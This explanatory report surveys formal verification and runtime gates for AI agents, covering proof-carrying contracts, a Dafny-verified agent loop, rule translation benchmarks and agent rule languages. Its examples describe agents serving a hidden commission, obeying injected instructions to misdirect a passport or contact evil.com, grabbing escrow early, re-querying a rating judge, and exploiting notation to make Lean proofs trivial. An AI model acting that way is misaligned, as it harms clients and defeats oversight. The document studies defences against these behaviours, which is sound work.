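The computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997. The code's supplier has to prove a weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that makes every possible outcome acceptable. If a transfer of *v* may incur a fee of up to 2 that counts towards the cap of 500, the weakest precondition is *spent* + *v* + 2 ≤ 500.

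*Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies this method to an agent's tool calls, one at a time. The agent can change its plans after each result, because it never has to prove anything about a whole plan. The framework has the components of guaranteed safe AI, but its world model only has to cover what the tools touch. Two parties, such as a client and a firm that supplies an agent, first sign a formal contract, which includes:

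- clauses, which must hold at every instant;
- a goal, whose proof triggers payment;
- a model of each tool, which lists every state that may arise during a call, including half-finished states, failures and changes that outsiders cause;
- a view, which fixes how much of the current state the agent can see.

A gate called the Airlock hosts the agent, holds the money and documents that the agreement covers, and runs the tools. With each call, the agent submits a proof. Write *C*(*s*) for "state *s* satisfies the clauses" and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) for "according to the tool's model, a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through state *s*′". The agent has to prove that, for every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and matches its view:

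- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and
- *C*(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds.

Without the requirement that at least one outcome exist, the agent could get permission for a call whose effects nobody had described. If the model listed no outcomes for some unusual input, no outcome could break a clause.

The Airlock itself works out this statement, which the framework calls the obligation, and passes it to a small checker along with the agent's proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call. If not, the Airlock returns an error message, and the agent can correct the proof or choose another action. The agent must not be able to alter the statement, because it could substitute an easier one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a system for submitting Lean proofs in which agents exploited changes of notation, which can make a demanding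 statement trivially true.

### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The travel contract has these clauses:

- Commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds the agency's payment of 300 euros in escrow, separate from the travel budget. A language model produces the ratings from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both parties fix at signing.

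The agency's agent prefers the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, and asks to book the first night there for 260 euros. The budget clause would hold, since the total would rise only from 0 to 260. But the Belvedere has no rating yet, so the booking would break the rating clause. The obligation is therefore false and has no valid proof, so the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. A second request returns the same recorded 5. Without that record, the agent could repeat the request until it got a high enough rating. If the judge gave an undeserved 7 one time in ten, ten independent requests would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one 7.

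The agent next obtains a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and asks to book the first night there for 900 euros. If the booking fails, the total stays at 0. If it succeeds, the total is at most 900, because the requested amount is a ceiling that includes fees. In both cases the total is within 2,000, the only hotel on the list has a rating of 8, and the passport has not moved. The proof covers both cases, the checker accepts it, and the Airlock makes the booking.

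Later, the agent receives an email with an instruction to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock blocks the attempt because the address is not the consulate's. The agent then tries to collect the escrow while the visa is pending, but it cannot prove the goal. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking for the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

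The Airlock stops the Belvedere booking and the misdirected passport without detecting the commission or identifying the email as an attack. It cannot check whether the Aurora is a good hotel. That clause still depends on a fallible model's rating, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher one.

### What a proof adds to an ordinary gate

The family could instead give a gate a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros a night. Three nights at 600 cost 1,800, so the rule protects the budget. But it also rejects a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900 and still be within the budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the obligation is the most permissive safe test. If another test uses the same view and tool models and never admits a call that could break a clause, then the obligation is true for every call that test admits.

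A program could evaluate the travel contract's obligation directly, since this takes only some addition and a few lookups. Proofs become more useful when the clauses are so expressive that no algorithm can settle every case. The gate in Ray's theorem has to determine whether an action would break the rule, whereas the Airlock only has to check a proof found by the agent or a separate program. But without a proof, the agent cannot act, even if its action would be harmless.

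Finding a proof also takes time, during which prices may change or messages may arrive. The Airlock therefore runs a control step repeatedly between calls, and each proof must stay valid for a stated number of these steps. The control step must itself protect the clauses, which can mean acting early. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100. The jobs cost up to 2 a minute and take up to 5 minutes to shut down. If the Airlock checks once a minute, it must begin the shutdown as soon as the bill passes 88, because waiting another minute and then shutting down could cost 12. The car with a backup brake needed a similar margin.

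### The theorems and their assumptions

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from when the agreement takes effect until it closes, even during a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is an induction like the one for the transfer cap. The control step starts the agreement in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every later control step or accepted call keeps them true.

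Another theorem guarantees that the Airlock settles the agreement only if the goal holds, and terminates it only after finding a condition such as a visa refusal. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination starts by then. The theorems do not guarantee that the agent ever arranges the trip or that the bank completes the payment, which are liveness properties.

These results rest on seven assumptions:

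- **Sound checking:** the checker accepts only valid proofs. An operator can require several independent checkers to agree, in which case one sound checker is enough.
- **Coverage:** each tool's model includes every state that can really arise during a call.
- **Control:** the control step starts the agreement in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls.
- **Execution:** the Airlock follows its published algorithm.
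- **Fidelity:** the records remain true of the world. If the record puts total commitments at 900 euros, no hotel can charge more.
- **Adequacy:** whenever accurate records satisfy the clauses, the situation is one that the parties regard as safe.
- **Isolation:** the agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs.

None of these concerns the agent's aims or ability, although isolation restricts its access. Under isolation, anything that can happen during a call could also happen if the agent were switched off after the call began. Engineers can therefore examine the tools once and apply the results to every agent.

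A public repository contains the definitions and theorems in Lean 4, with proofs that Lean has checked. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular booking service satisfies those assumptions. The two-hotel session is an illustration with schematic proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* leaves for future work the measurement of how often agents find proofs in time, what this costs and how much useful work they complete. It therefore gives no evidence about the safe success rate of real agents.

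### A proof about the PocketFlow framework

An agent framework is software that repeatedly prompts a model for its next action and carries it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to verify the central loop of PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. PocketFlow represents a task as a graph in which each node does a piece of work and its output determines which node runs next. The Dafny code represents the model as a procedure with no body that returns an action, so the verifier has to allow for every action that the interface can express.

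The method applies to what Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable properties. A program can check these properties from the action and its arguments, the resulting effect and the system's state, without interpreting the meaning of the model's text. The cap and revocation rules qualify, but the personal-data rule and a rule against deception do not.

For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney proved that the model can read files only inside a designated workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. This policy is modest because the approved list restricts which tools the model may call but not what it does with them. If the list included a payment tool, the model could transfer any amount. An engineer could add a cap but would have to extend the proof. Moon and Varshney also warn that the guarantee loses its value if the interface offers a general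 command shell, because that one permitted action can do almost anything.

The proof works by refinement, which connects a simple description of a system to a more detailed one. The two must start in matching states, and every step of the detailed system must correspond to a step of the simple system with the same action, a matching effect and matching states afterwards. Whenever the simple system's step obeys the policy, the corresponding detailed step must obey it too. If the simple system always obeys the policy, then by induction so does the detailed one, in runs of any length.

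For the transfer cap, the simple system might store only a total, while the detailed one stores a list of transfers. Their states match if the list adds up to the total. When the detailed system adds a transfer of 50 to a list containing 300 and 150, the simple system's total goes from 450 to 500. When the detailed system refuses a further transfer of 60, neither state changes. If a bug made the detailed system record a transfer twice, the states would no longer match and the proof would fail.

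Dafny's compiler then translates the verified code into Python. The theorem applies to the system as written in Dafny, so the operator still has to trust the compiler, the computer and the code that converts the model's text into actions. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with both permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted ones.

### Specifications that are trivially true

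Two Claude models wrote the specification, the formal description of the framework, and the proofs. This saves much specialist labour, but a specification can pass verification without restricting anything. A language model that has read the code may also restate what the code does, including its bugs. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that writes the safety properties, which receives only a description of the interface and a template for the properties.

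Each specification also has to pass several tests before the final verification:

- It must be well-formed Dafny code, which the software checks with a limit of 30 seconds.
- The software removes most of the content from the proof and runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the specification demanded too little.
- A language model introduces a plausible error into the proof file. If verification still succeeds, the specification cannot distinguish a faithful description from a faulty one.

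Moon and Varshney tried the process twice on each of two workflows, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. All four runs passed the tests and the final verification, even though one specification contained a property that protected nothing. The final verification took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow.

The workflow let the agent read documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for file reads, tool calls and steps. When the code was hidden, the language model treated each document as a tool call, so the property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. When the code was visible, the language model correctly did not treat documents as tool calls, and it left the record of tool calls empty. The property was then true whatever documents the agent read, because an empty record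 contains no unapproved calls. The tests missed this because they alter other parts of the proof.

Moon and Varshney propose a further test to check that each property applies to something that can happen. In this case, hiding the code gave the better specification, but two workflows are too few to show how often it would help.

### A governance design checked in 324 states

Model checking explores a system's possible states one by one. Sharma (2026) applies it in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* to a design for agents in regulated settings such as hospitals. The design turns a policy into a grammar and blocks a language model from generating any token that would lead to a forbidden action. It also spreads policy updates across many machines and runs its checks on protected hardware.

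Sharma described the design in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps. The description has one agent, up to five policy versions and three possible actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case to refer to a human. Sharma checked it with TLC, a program that starts from the initial state, works out every possible next state, and repeats this for each new state it finds. TLC found 324 distinct states in a graph of depth 8, and the system did not permit an invalid action in any of them.

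Within those limits, the result is as conclusive as a proof. It covers orders of events that ordinary tests could easily miss, such as a policy update that arrives during an agent's action. Sharma appeals to the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors already show up in small cases. This rule of thumb gives some reason to expect larger versions to work, but the check would miss an error that appears only with a second agent or a sixth policy version. Induction has no such limit, so the PocketFlow proof covers runs of any length.

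Sharma acknowledges that the model also leaves out realistic conflicts between policy updates. The model labels each dose as safe or unsafe from the start, so the check shows that the design refuses a dose labelled unsafe, but not that a real system would classify doses correctly.

Compliance also depends on which version of the policy applies. Sharma calculates that a machine may keep using an old policy for up to 59 seconds after an update. In that time, 5,000 agents each making 100 recommendations an hour would make about 8,194 under the old policy. The design is meant to enforce policies in under a millisecond, but Sharma has not yet measured its speed on the intended hardware.

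### What lies outside the proof

A verifier compares a program with a description but cannot inspect the bank or the hotel. The description can be wrong about small details of timing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the payment software to record each instruction before sending it, because the bank may charge the account before it replies. If the software recorded payments only after the reply, a lost connection could leave a 100-euro charge out of the total, and the next proof would start from the wrong figure.

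An agent can also have effects through routes that the description omits. If its language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even when every tool call carries a valid proof. A sandbox can close off other routes, but operators usually rely on audits rather than proofs of the sandbox and the operating system beneath it. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

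A specification that is not trivially true can still be wrong. The PocketFlow theorem guarantees that the name of every file the model reads begins with the name of the workspace. If the workspace is "/work", then on many systems "/work/../private/key" meets this condition but refers to a file outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such names first, the model could read a private file without violating the theorem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that software could search for outcomes that satisfy every clause of a contract but that the parties would reject, and show the parties those outcomes before they sign. Nobody has yet shown how many mistakes this would catch.

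The framework also has the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. The Airlock's operator might be responsible for isolation, the payment provider for respecting spending limits, and the hotel for keeping the room. These are promises by firms about their own conduct, so if the hotel gives the room to someone else, the family needs a legal contract to recover its loss.

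## Experiments on turning written rules into formal ones

Every proof and gate starts from a formal specification, but the people who decide what an agent may do usually write in English, so someone has to translate their rules. If the translation is wrong, a checker may find no violation in an unsafe plan. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance and consider specification the field's bottleneck.

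### What "all subdomains" leaves open

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a client who hires a security firm to test its website for weaknesses. The firm's agent can carry out real attacks, so the client sets limits in a letter. The agent may test "all subdomains" of example.com, but it may send only GET and HEAD web requests, and no more than 10,000 in total. It may not use local files or start other programs, and it may send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

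"All subdomains" looks precise, because a subdomain is any name that ends in ".example.com". But a name only points to a machine, and the client may not own that machine. The letter leaves several questions open:

- A subdomain may be an alias for a machine at a content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many other firms. May the agent attack that company's machine?
- A subdomain may point to a private address inside an internal network. Did the client mean to include internal systems?
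- A page on a subdomain may redirect visitors to another domain. May the agent follow?

David and colleagues settle such questions with a scope predicate, a test that is either true or false for each target. The firm writes a pattern of names, and software turns it into a test on targets, identified by details such as the network address and the port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). Suppose the firm finds that the client controls two machines. The predicate could then be:

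*S*(*address*, *port*) = (*address* is 203.0.113.10 or 203.0.113.11) and *port* is 443

The delivery network's machine and the internal system fail this test, so the gate blocks requests to them. The gate also tests each redirect as a new request. In David and colleagues' sample run, the gate allows the agent's request for a page on a subdomain, but blocks the redirect from that page to admin.example-corp.com. It blocks an attack on the login page because the attack uses a POST request. It also blocks a request to evil.com, which the agent tries to make because of hidden instructions on a malicious page.

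The predicate always gives an answer, but it may not be the one the client wanted. If the client's shop runs on the delivery network, the test will miss it. Adding the network's address might let the agent attack other companies' sites, because many sites can share one address. If the client moves its website to a new machine during the test, the list of addresses will be out of date. The framework's main theorems, which Lean has checked, hold for any predicate, including a wrong one.

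Formalising the letter's other limits also requires decisions. The formal version counts the requests that are sent, so the agent cannot lower the count by batching them in its plan. It enforces the limit on reports only for data flows that the tools declare, and does not search messages for hidden findings. The verified core cannot express time windows, which matter in practice.

### How often language models translate correctly

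Writing formal specifications by hand takes expertise, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a domain file describes the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The models received the domain file and an English description, and had to write the problem file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Dantas and colleagues cite the benchmark's results, in which models translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions correctly.

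Different files can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues compared graphs rather than text. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, fills in facts that the goal implies, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the graphs identical. A file that uses different names for the blocks can therefore pass, but one that reverses the order of the blocks in the tower fails, even if a planner can solve it.

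Without examples, GPT-4o wrote files of which 96.1 per cent could be parsed and 94.4 per cent could be solved, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained further on the task, scored 34.2 per cent. In many of the errors, the models declared types of objects, such as "block" or "room", in domains that do not use types, probably because they had seen other versions that do. Accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored types, so the low figures partly reflect a failure to follow the supplied domain file, which is easier to detect than a misunderstood goal.

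A newer test gave much better results. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models from 2025 to translate 90 goals written by colleagues at their company, Filuta AI. Half of the goals could not be translated, and the right answer for those was to recognise this. The models gave the right answer for 92 to 96 per cent of the goals.

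Results for temporal logic also vary. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system whose formulas were nearly always well formed but usually had the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports better results with small open models:

| Source | What the model wrote | Model or system | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | whole planning problem | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
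| *NeuroNL2LTL* | temporal-logic formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | temporal-logic formula | NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | temporal-logic formula | Qwen2.5-14B with LTLGuard | nearly all | 78.6% |
| Balyo and colleagues | goal only, or a refusal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | all | 96% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show a steady improvement over time. Balyo and colleagues' models had to write only the goal, while Zuo and colleagues' models also had to list the objects and describe the starting state. Balyo and colleagues also refined their prompt after early trials, which may have raised their scores. The scoring methods differ too. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge meaning, because correct formulas may use different names for the same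 facts and so cannot be formally compared directly.

Even in the best results, each of Balyo and colleagues' six models wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 goals that had no translation. This error is dangerous because, if a model made it with a client's rule, the gate would enforce a rule the client never asked for, and nothing would look wrong.

Newer models still have this problem. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1 mini write whole problem files and revise them up to twice. They accepted a file if it used the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner could solve it, and a second call to the model judged that it matched the description. Files often passed these checks without matching the reference version. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on problems with durations and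 quantities. For most domains, however, the comparison with the reference was structural, so it may have counted some correct files as mismatches.

### A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning

Suppose a user tells the payment assistant: "Make a transfer only if I have approved it." Let *transfer* be true at a step where a transfer goes out, and *approved* at a step where the user's approval for it is on record. The correct formula is

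G (transfer → approved)

A translator who reads "only if" as "if" will write

G (approved → transfer)

Both formulas are well formed. But the reversed one requires a transfer whenever an approval is on record, and it allows transfers that nobody has approved:

| Approval on record | Transfer goes out | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | complies | complies |
| yes | no | complies | violation |
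| no | yes | violation | complies |
| no | no | complies | complies |

A parser accepts the reversed formula because it checks only how the symbols are arranged. Temporal logic has few symbols and a simple grammar, which a model can learn from examples. To get the meaning right, the model also has to interpret words such as "only", "unless" and "until", and match each symbol to the fact it stands for.

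In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models often reversed the if-then operator when translating one of the requirements.

Other automatic checks would also miss the error. A program can check that at least one trace satisfies a formula and at least one violates it, but the reversed formula passes both tests. Of NeuroNL2LTL's formulas, 86.2 per cent were well formed and passed such checks, but only 27.8 per cent were correct. More than half therefore passed these checks but had the wrong meaning.

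### Legal obligations in Wolfram Language

Translations into executable code can fail in the same way. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, James Wiles describes how he asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four statements of obligation. He ran the code, asked for corrections and eventually accepted all four translations. Only while preparing the 2026 paper did he discover that three of them were wrong:

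- **People without ties, and blond people, must leave the room.** The code ordered everyone to leave. Three of the model's four test cases were people who really did have to leave, so the results looked right. The fourth was Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, and nobody noticed that the code had ordered her out too.
- **If a manager must do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda.** The code checked whether the action was on a list but never whether the person was a manager. One of the model's own comments predicted that Dave, who was not a manager, would create no obligation. The code created one anyway.
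- **A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station.** The code measured distance along the Earth's surface. A satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would therefore count as zero kilometres away.

The other statement was "Every man is obliged to run". Its translation worked, but it treated any person passed to it as a man, so changing the definition of "man" would mean rewriting the rule.

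The experiment used one old model, one session and one judge, so it does not show how often current models make such errors. It does show that a motivated author can run the code, read the results and still miss the mistakes. When the model called a function that did not exist, the error was easy to find because the code would not run, but the three wrong translations ran without any warning.

Human-written tests can be wrong too. Wiles also wrote rules for an imaginary robot guard dog, and some of his tests failed even though the rules had worked correctly, though this kind of mistake is at least easy to notice.

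### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

Researchers wrote statutes as programs long before language models existed. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which translated much of the 1981 Act into rules a computer could apply. Under one provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. The program could prompt the user for the place and date of birth and the parents' status, then determine whether this provision applied.

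The Act was suited to formalisation because much of it consists of definitions with stated conditions. But it also has vague terms such as "good character". The program left these undefined and could ask the user whether the condition held, then reason from the answer.

Exceptions are another difficulty, because statutes often state a general rule and change it several paragraphs later. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented in 2021, lets programmers organise code the same way. In US tax law, for example, a person who sells a home can often exclude up to 250,000 dollars of the gain from taxable income, but some couples who file jointly can exclude up to 500,000. A Catala programmer writes the first amount as the default and the second as an exception, each next to the corresponding paragraph of the statute, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Merigoux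 and colleagues found a bug in the official software for French family benefits when they coded the rules in Catala.

The DAPRECO knowledge base is a formal translation of provisions of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define legal categories. But even the short statement about ties and blond hair needs several nested variables for events and times when it is written formally. Wiles doubts that any lawyer would write such a formula.

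### Traffic rules and the safe distance

Researchers have made especially good progress in formalising road traffic rules, because many of the relevant facts are numbers that a car can measure. German law requires drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough back to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translated this and other German motorway rules into temporal logic. Roughly, their version requires a car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The legal text contains no such exception, but a driver cannot restore the gap immediately after another car moves into it.

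German law forbids braking hard without a compelling reason. To formalise this rule, a programmer has to replace "compelling reason" with measurable conditions. If those conditions mention only other vehicles, a driver who brakes hard for a deer breaks the formal rule but not the law.

"Safe distance" needs a formula as well. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye published in 2017, defines it for two cars in the same lane:

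*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, *ρ* is 1 second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. During its response time, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, so it travels 81.5 metres in all. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

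RSS also assigns blame. When the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b*. If it fails to and hits the front car, it is to blame. If another car going at the same speed cuts in only 30 metres ahead, that car created the danger and is to blame for any collision, provided the car behind responds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give similar definitions for other manoeuvres and argue by induction that no collisions would occur if every car followed the rules and the model's assumptions held.

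A common objection is that the answer depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| original values | 56.5 m |
| rear car brakes at 8 instead of 4 | 26.25 m |
| both cars brake about 1 less hard, as on a 10 per cent downhill slope | about 73 m |
| front car stops instantly, as if it hit a wall | 81.5 m |

If engineers assume weak brakes, the gap is nearly three seconds long, and other drivers may keep moving into it. A car programmed on the assumption of strong brakes may hit the one in front on a wet road, even at the prescribed distance. Philip Koopman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that slopes, curves and road grip all affect braking, and that a car may not have accurate values for them. It also has no way to obtain the braking ability of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the measured gap is correct, so a sensor that overestimates it by 10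 metres undermines the guarantee.

Blame in RSS also differs from fault in law. A court could find a manufacturer liable for choosing an unrealistic value of *b*, even if the car obeyed the formula. It could also ask whether a careful driver would have seen that the other car was about to cut in. IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, specifies which assumptions developers should make explicit about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. It does not set the values, so developers still have to decide what is reasonable before they can calculate a distance.

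### Ways to catch a wrong specification

**Clarifying questions.** The security firm could ask its client about the delivery network before the test begins, but only if it notices that the letter is ambiguous. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) suggest recording each request in a form with required fields. "Notify the customer", for example, might mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking someone for approval. If the field for the type of action is empty, the software prompts the user for it. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiment. Balyo and colleagues provide some practical evidence that models can be made to flag unclear goals. Their early prompts often led models to invent translations, and adding examples of goals that could not be expressed reduced the problem. Dantas and colleagues report that tools make fewer errors when they question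 the user about temporal-logic formulas, but that errors persist when a requirement is new or ambiguous.

**Generated counterexamples.** A program can search for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree and show it to the user. For the approval rule, it would show a transfer made without approval, and the user could say, without reading any logic, whether the assistant should be allowed to make it. Alice's case shows that such examples can expose an error, but only if someone looks at the result. The method needs a second formula or a person's expectation to compare against, so it may miss situations that nobody has considered.

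People are unreliable at checking formal rules by reading the formulas. In a 2023 experiment, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent in a simple game safe while it completed its task. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, and those with experience of formal methods were often overconfident.

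**Reviewed templates.** Many rules have the same form, such as "*p* never happens after *q*". Experts can check a formula for each form once, so that a translator only has to choose a template and fill in the facts. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications in the 1990s and found that 92 per cent matched one of a small set of patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists several systems that work this way, including some that use language models to fill in the template. A translator can still choose the wrong template or fill it in incorrectly, for example by swapping *p* and *q*, which reverses the rule.

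LTLGuard restricts the model to valid grammar and shows it relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, a small model, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10 to about 93 per cent and the share with the right meaning from 7 to 40 per cent. With the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, nearly all formulas were already well formed without this help, and the share with the right meaning rose from 68.5 to 78.6 per cent.

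Comparing several translations of the same rule can expose mistakes. If two translators are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Software can compare their formulas and flag any disagreement for a person to check. But models may share training data and habits. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, several models reversed the same requirement, so their agreement would have made the wrong formula look reliable. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

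Splitting a long requirement into smaller parts also reduces errors, but Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent on open-ended tasks. So if a rule controls payments, someone still has to test the translation on cases chosen to expose mistakes, such as an unapproved transfer.

### "Reasonable" and other open terms

Some legal words have no precise meaning to translate. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but people can disagree about roller skates or a toy car. As with Kaplow's standards, somebody has to decide such cases when they arise. Wiles argues that words such as "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" are hard to formalise by design, because they leave room for context and changing social norms.

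A programmer can replace a vague word with a precise test, but the test is a different rule. Suppose a user tells the payment assistant to make only "reasonable" transfers, and a programmer turns this into a cap of 500 per recipient per day. The gate will block 600 for an urgent repair that the user would gladly have paid for. It will also allow 50 to each of 40 strangers, a total of 2,000 that the user would probably call unreasonable.

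The gate can instead leave the word undefined and refer the decision to a person, as the nationality program could. The programmer might allow transfers of up to 100 to people the user has paid before, block everything above 5,000, and have the gate refer the rest to the user. This keeps human judgement for the cases that need it, but the user has to be available and willing to read each request carefully. Someone also has to decide that 100 and 5,000 are reasonable limits before the assistant starts work.

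## Experiments with gates and monitors on language-model agents

A correctly translated rule must still work on a real agent, which may be halfway through a task when the gate refuses a call. Since 2025, researchers have built several kinds of gate for language-model agents. They differ mainly in what a rule can refer to and how the agent can continue after a refusal. In most tests, the gate's designers also wrote the rules or chose the tasks. Rival teams have tested a few of the gates, but they have their own systems to promote.

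### Rules triggered by an event

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement action. The payment assistant's cap could look like this:

```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check exceeds_daily_cap
enforce stop
end
```

When the assistant proposes a transfer, AgentSpec holds the call and runs exceeds_daily_cap, a Python function that somebody has to write separately. The function can use the user's request and the trace so far, and it returns "true" if the transfer would take the recipient's daily total over 500. The rule language has no arithmetic, so most of the work goes into writing functions like this one, and an error in one does as much damage as an error in the rule.

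The action "stop" ends the assistant's run. If it has already sent 450 and tries to send 60, it cannot then send 50 instead. A rule can instead leave the decision to the user, trigger a preset action, or tell the language model about the violation and let it propose another action. Under Wang and colleagues' own bank-transfer rule, the user must confirm any payment to someone outside the family.

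The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91 per cent, which fits the researchers' claim of over 90 per cent. The researchers also played the part of the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. Since every instruction was risky, the test does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

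The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases.

The third agent drove a simulated car through eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic rules or got stuck. With AgentSpec, it passed every run. But the rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project, so the result shows that AgentSpec can apply such rules but is weak evidence of how they would work in new situations.

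Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the code and household agents took 25 and 10 seconds to run. These figures leave out time spent waiting for a user or language model to reply.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in cases it had not seen, but they prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the rules were too broad. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

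### Rules about the order of calls

Many policies concern the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rule language has built-in terms for order. A rule that every transfer needs an earlier approval for the same recipient and amount would read roughly:

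Before(transfer(recipient = *r*, amount = *v*), True, approve(recipient = *s*, amount = *w*), *r* = *s* and *v* = *w*)

"True" means that the rule applies to all transfers. The rule requires only a matching approval somewhere earlier in the trace, so one approval of 50 for Ana would cover any number of later transfers of 50 to her, which the user probably did not intend.

Agent-C handles each tool call in these steps:

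1. The language model generates a call, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need in the tools' own records, such as which customer an order belongs to.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, then translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
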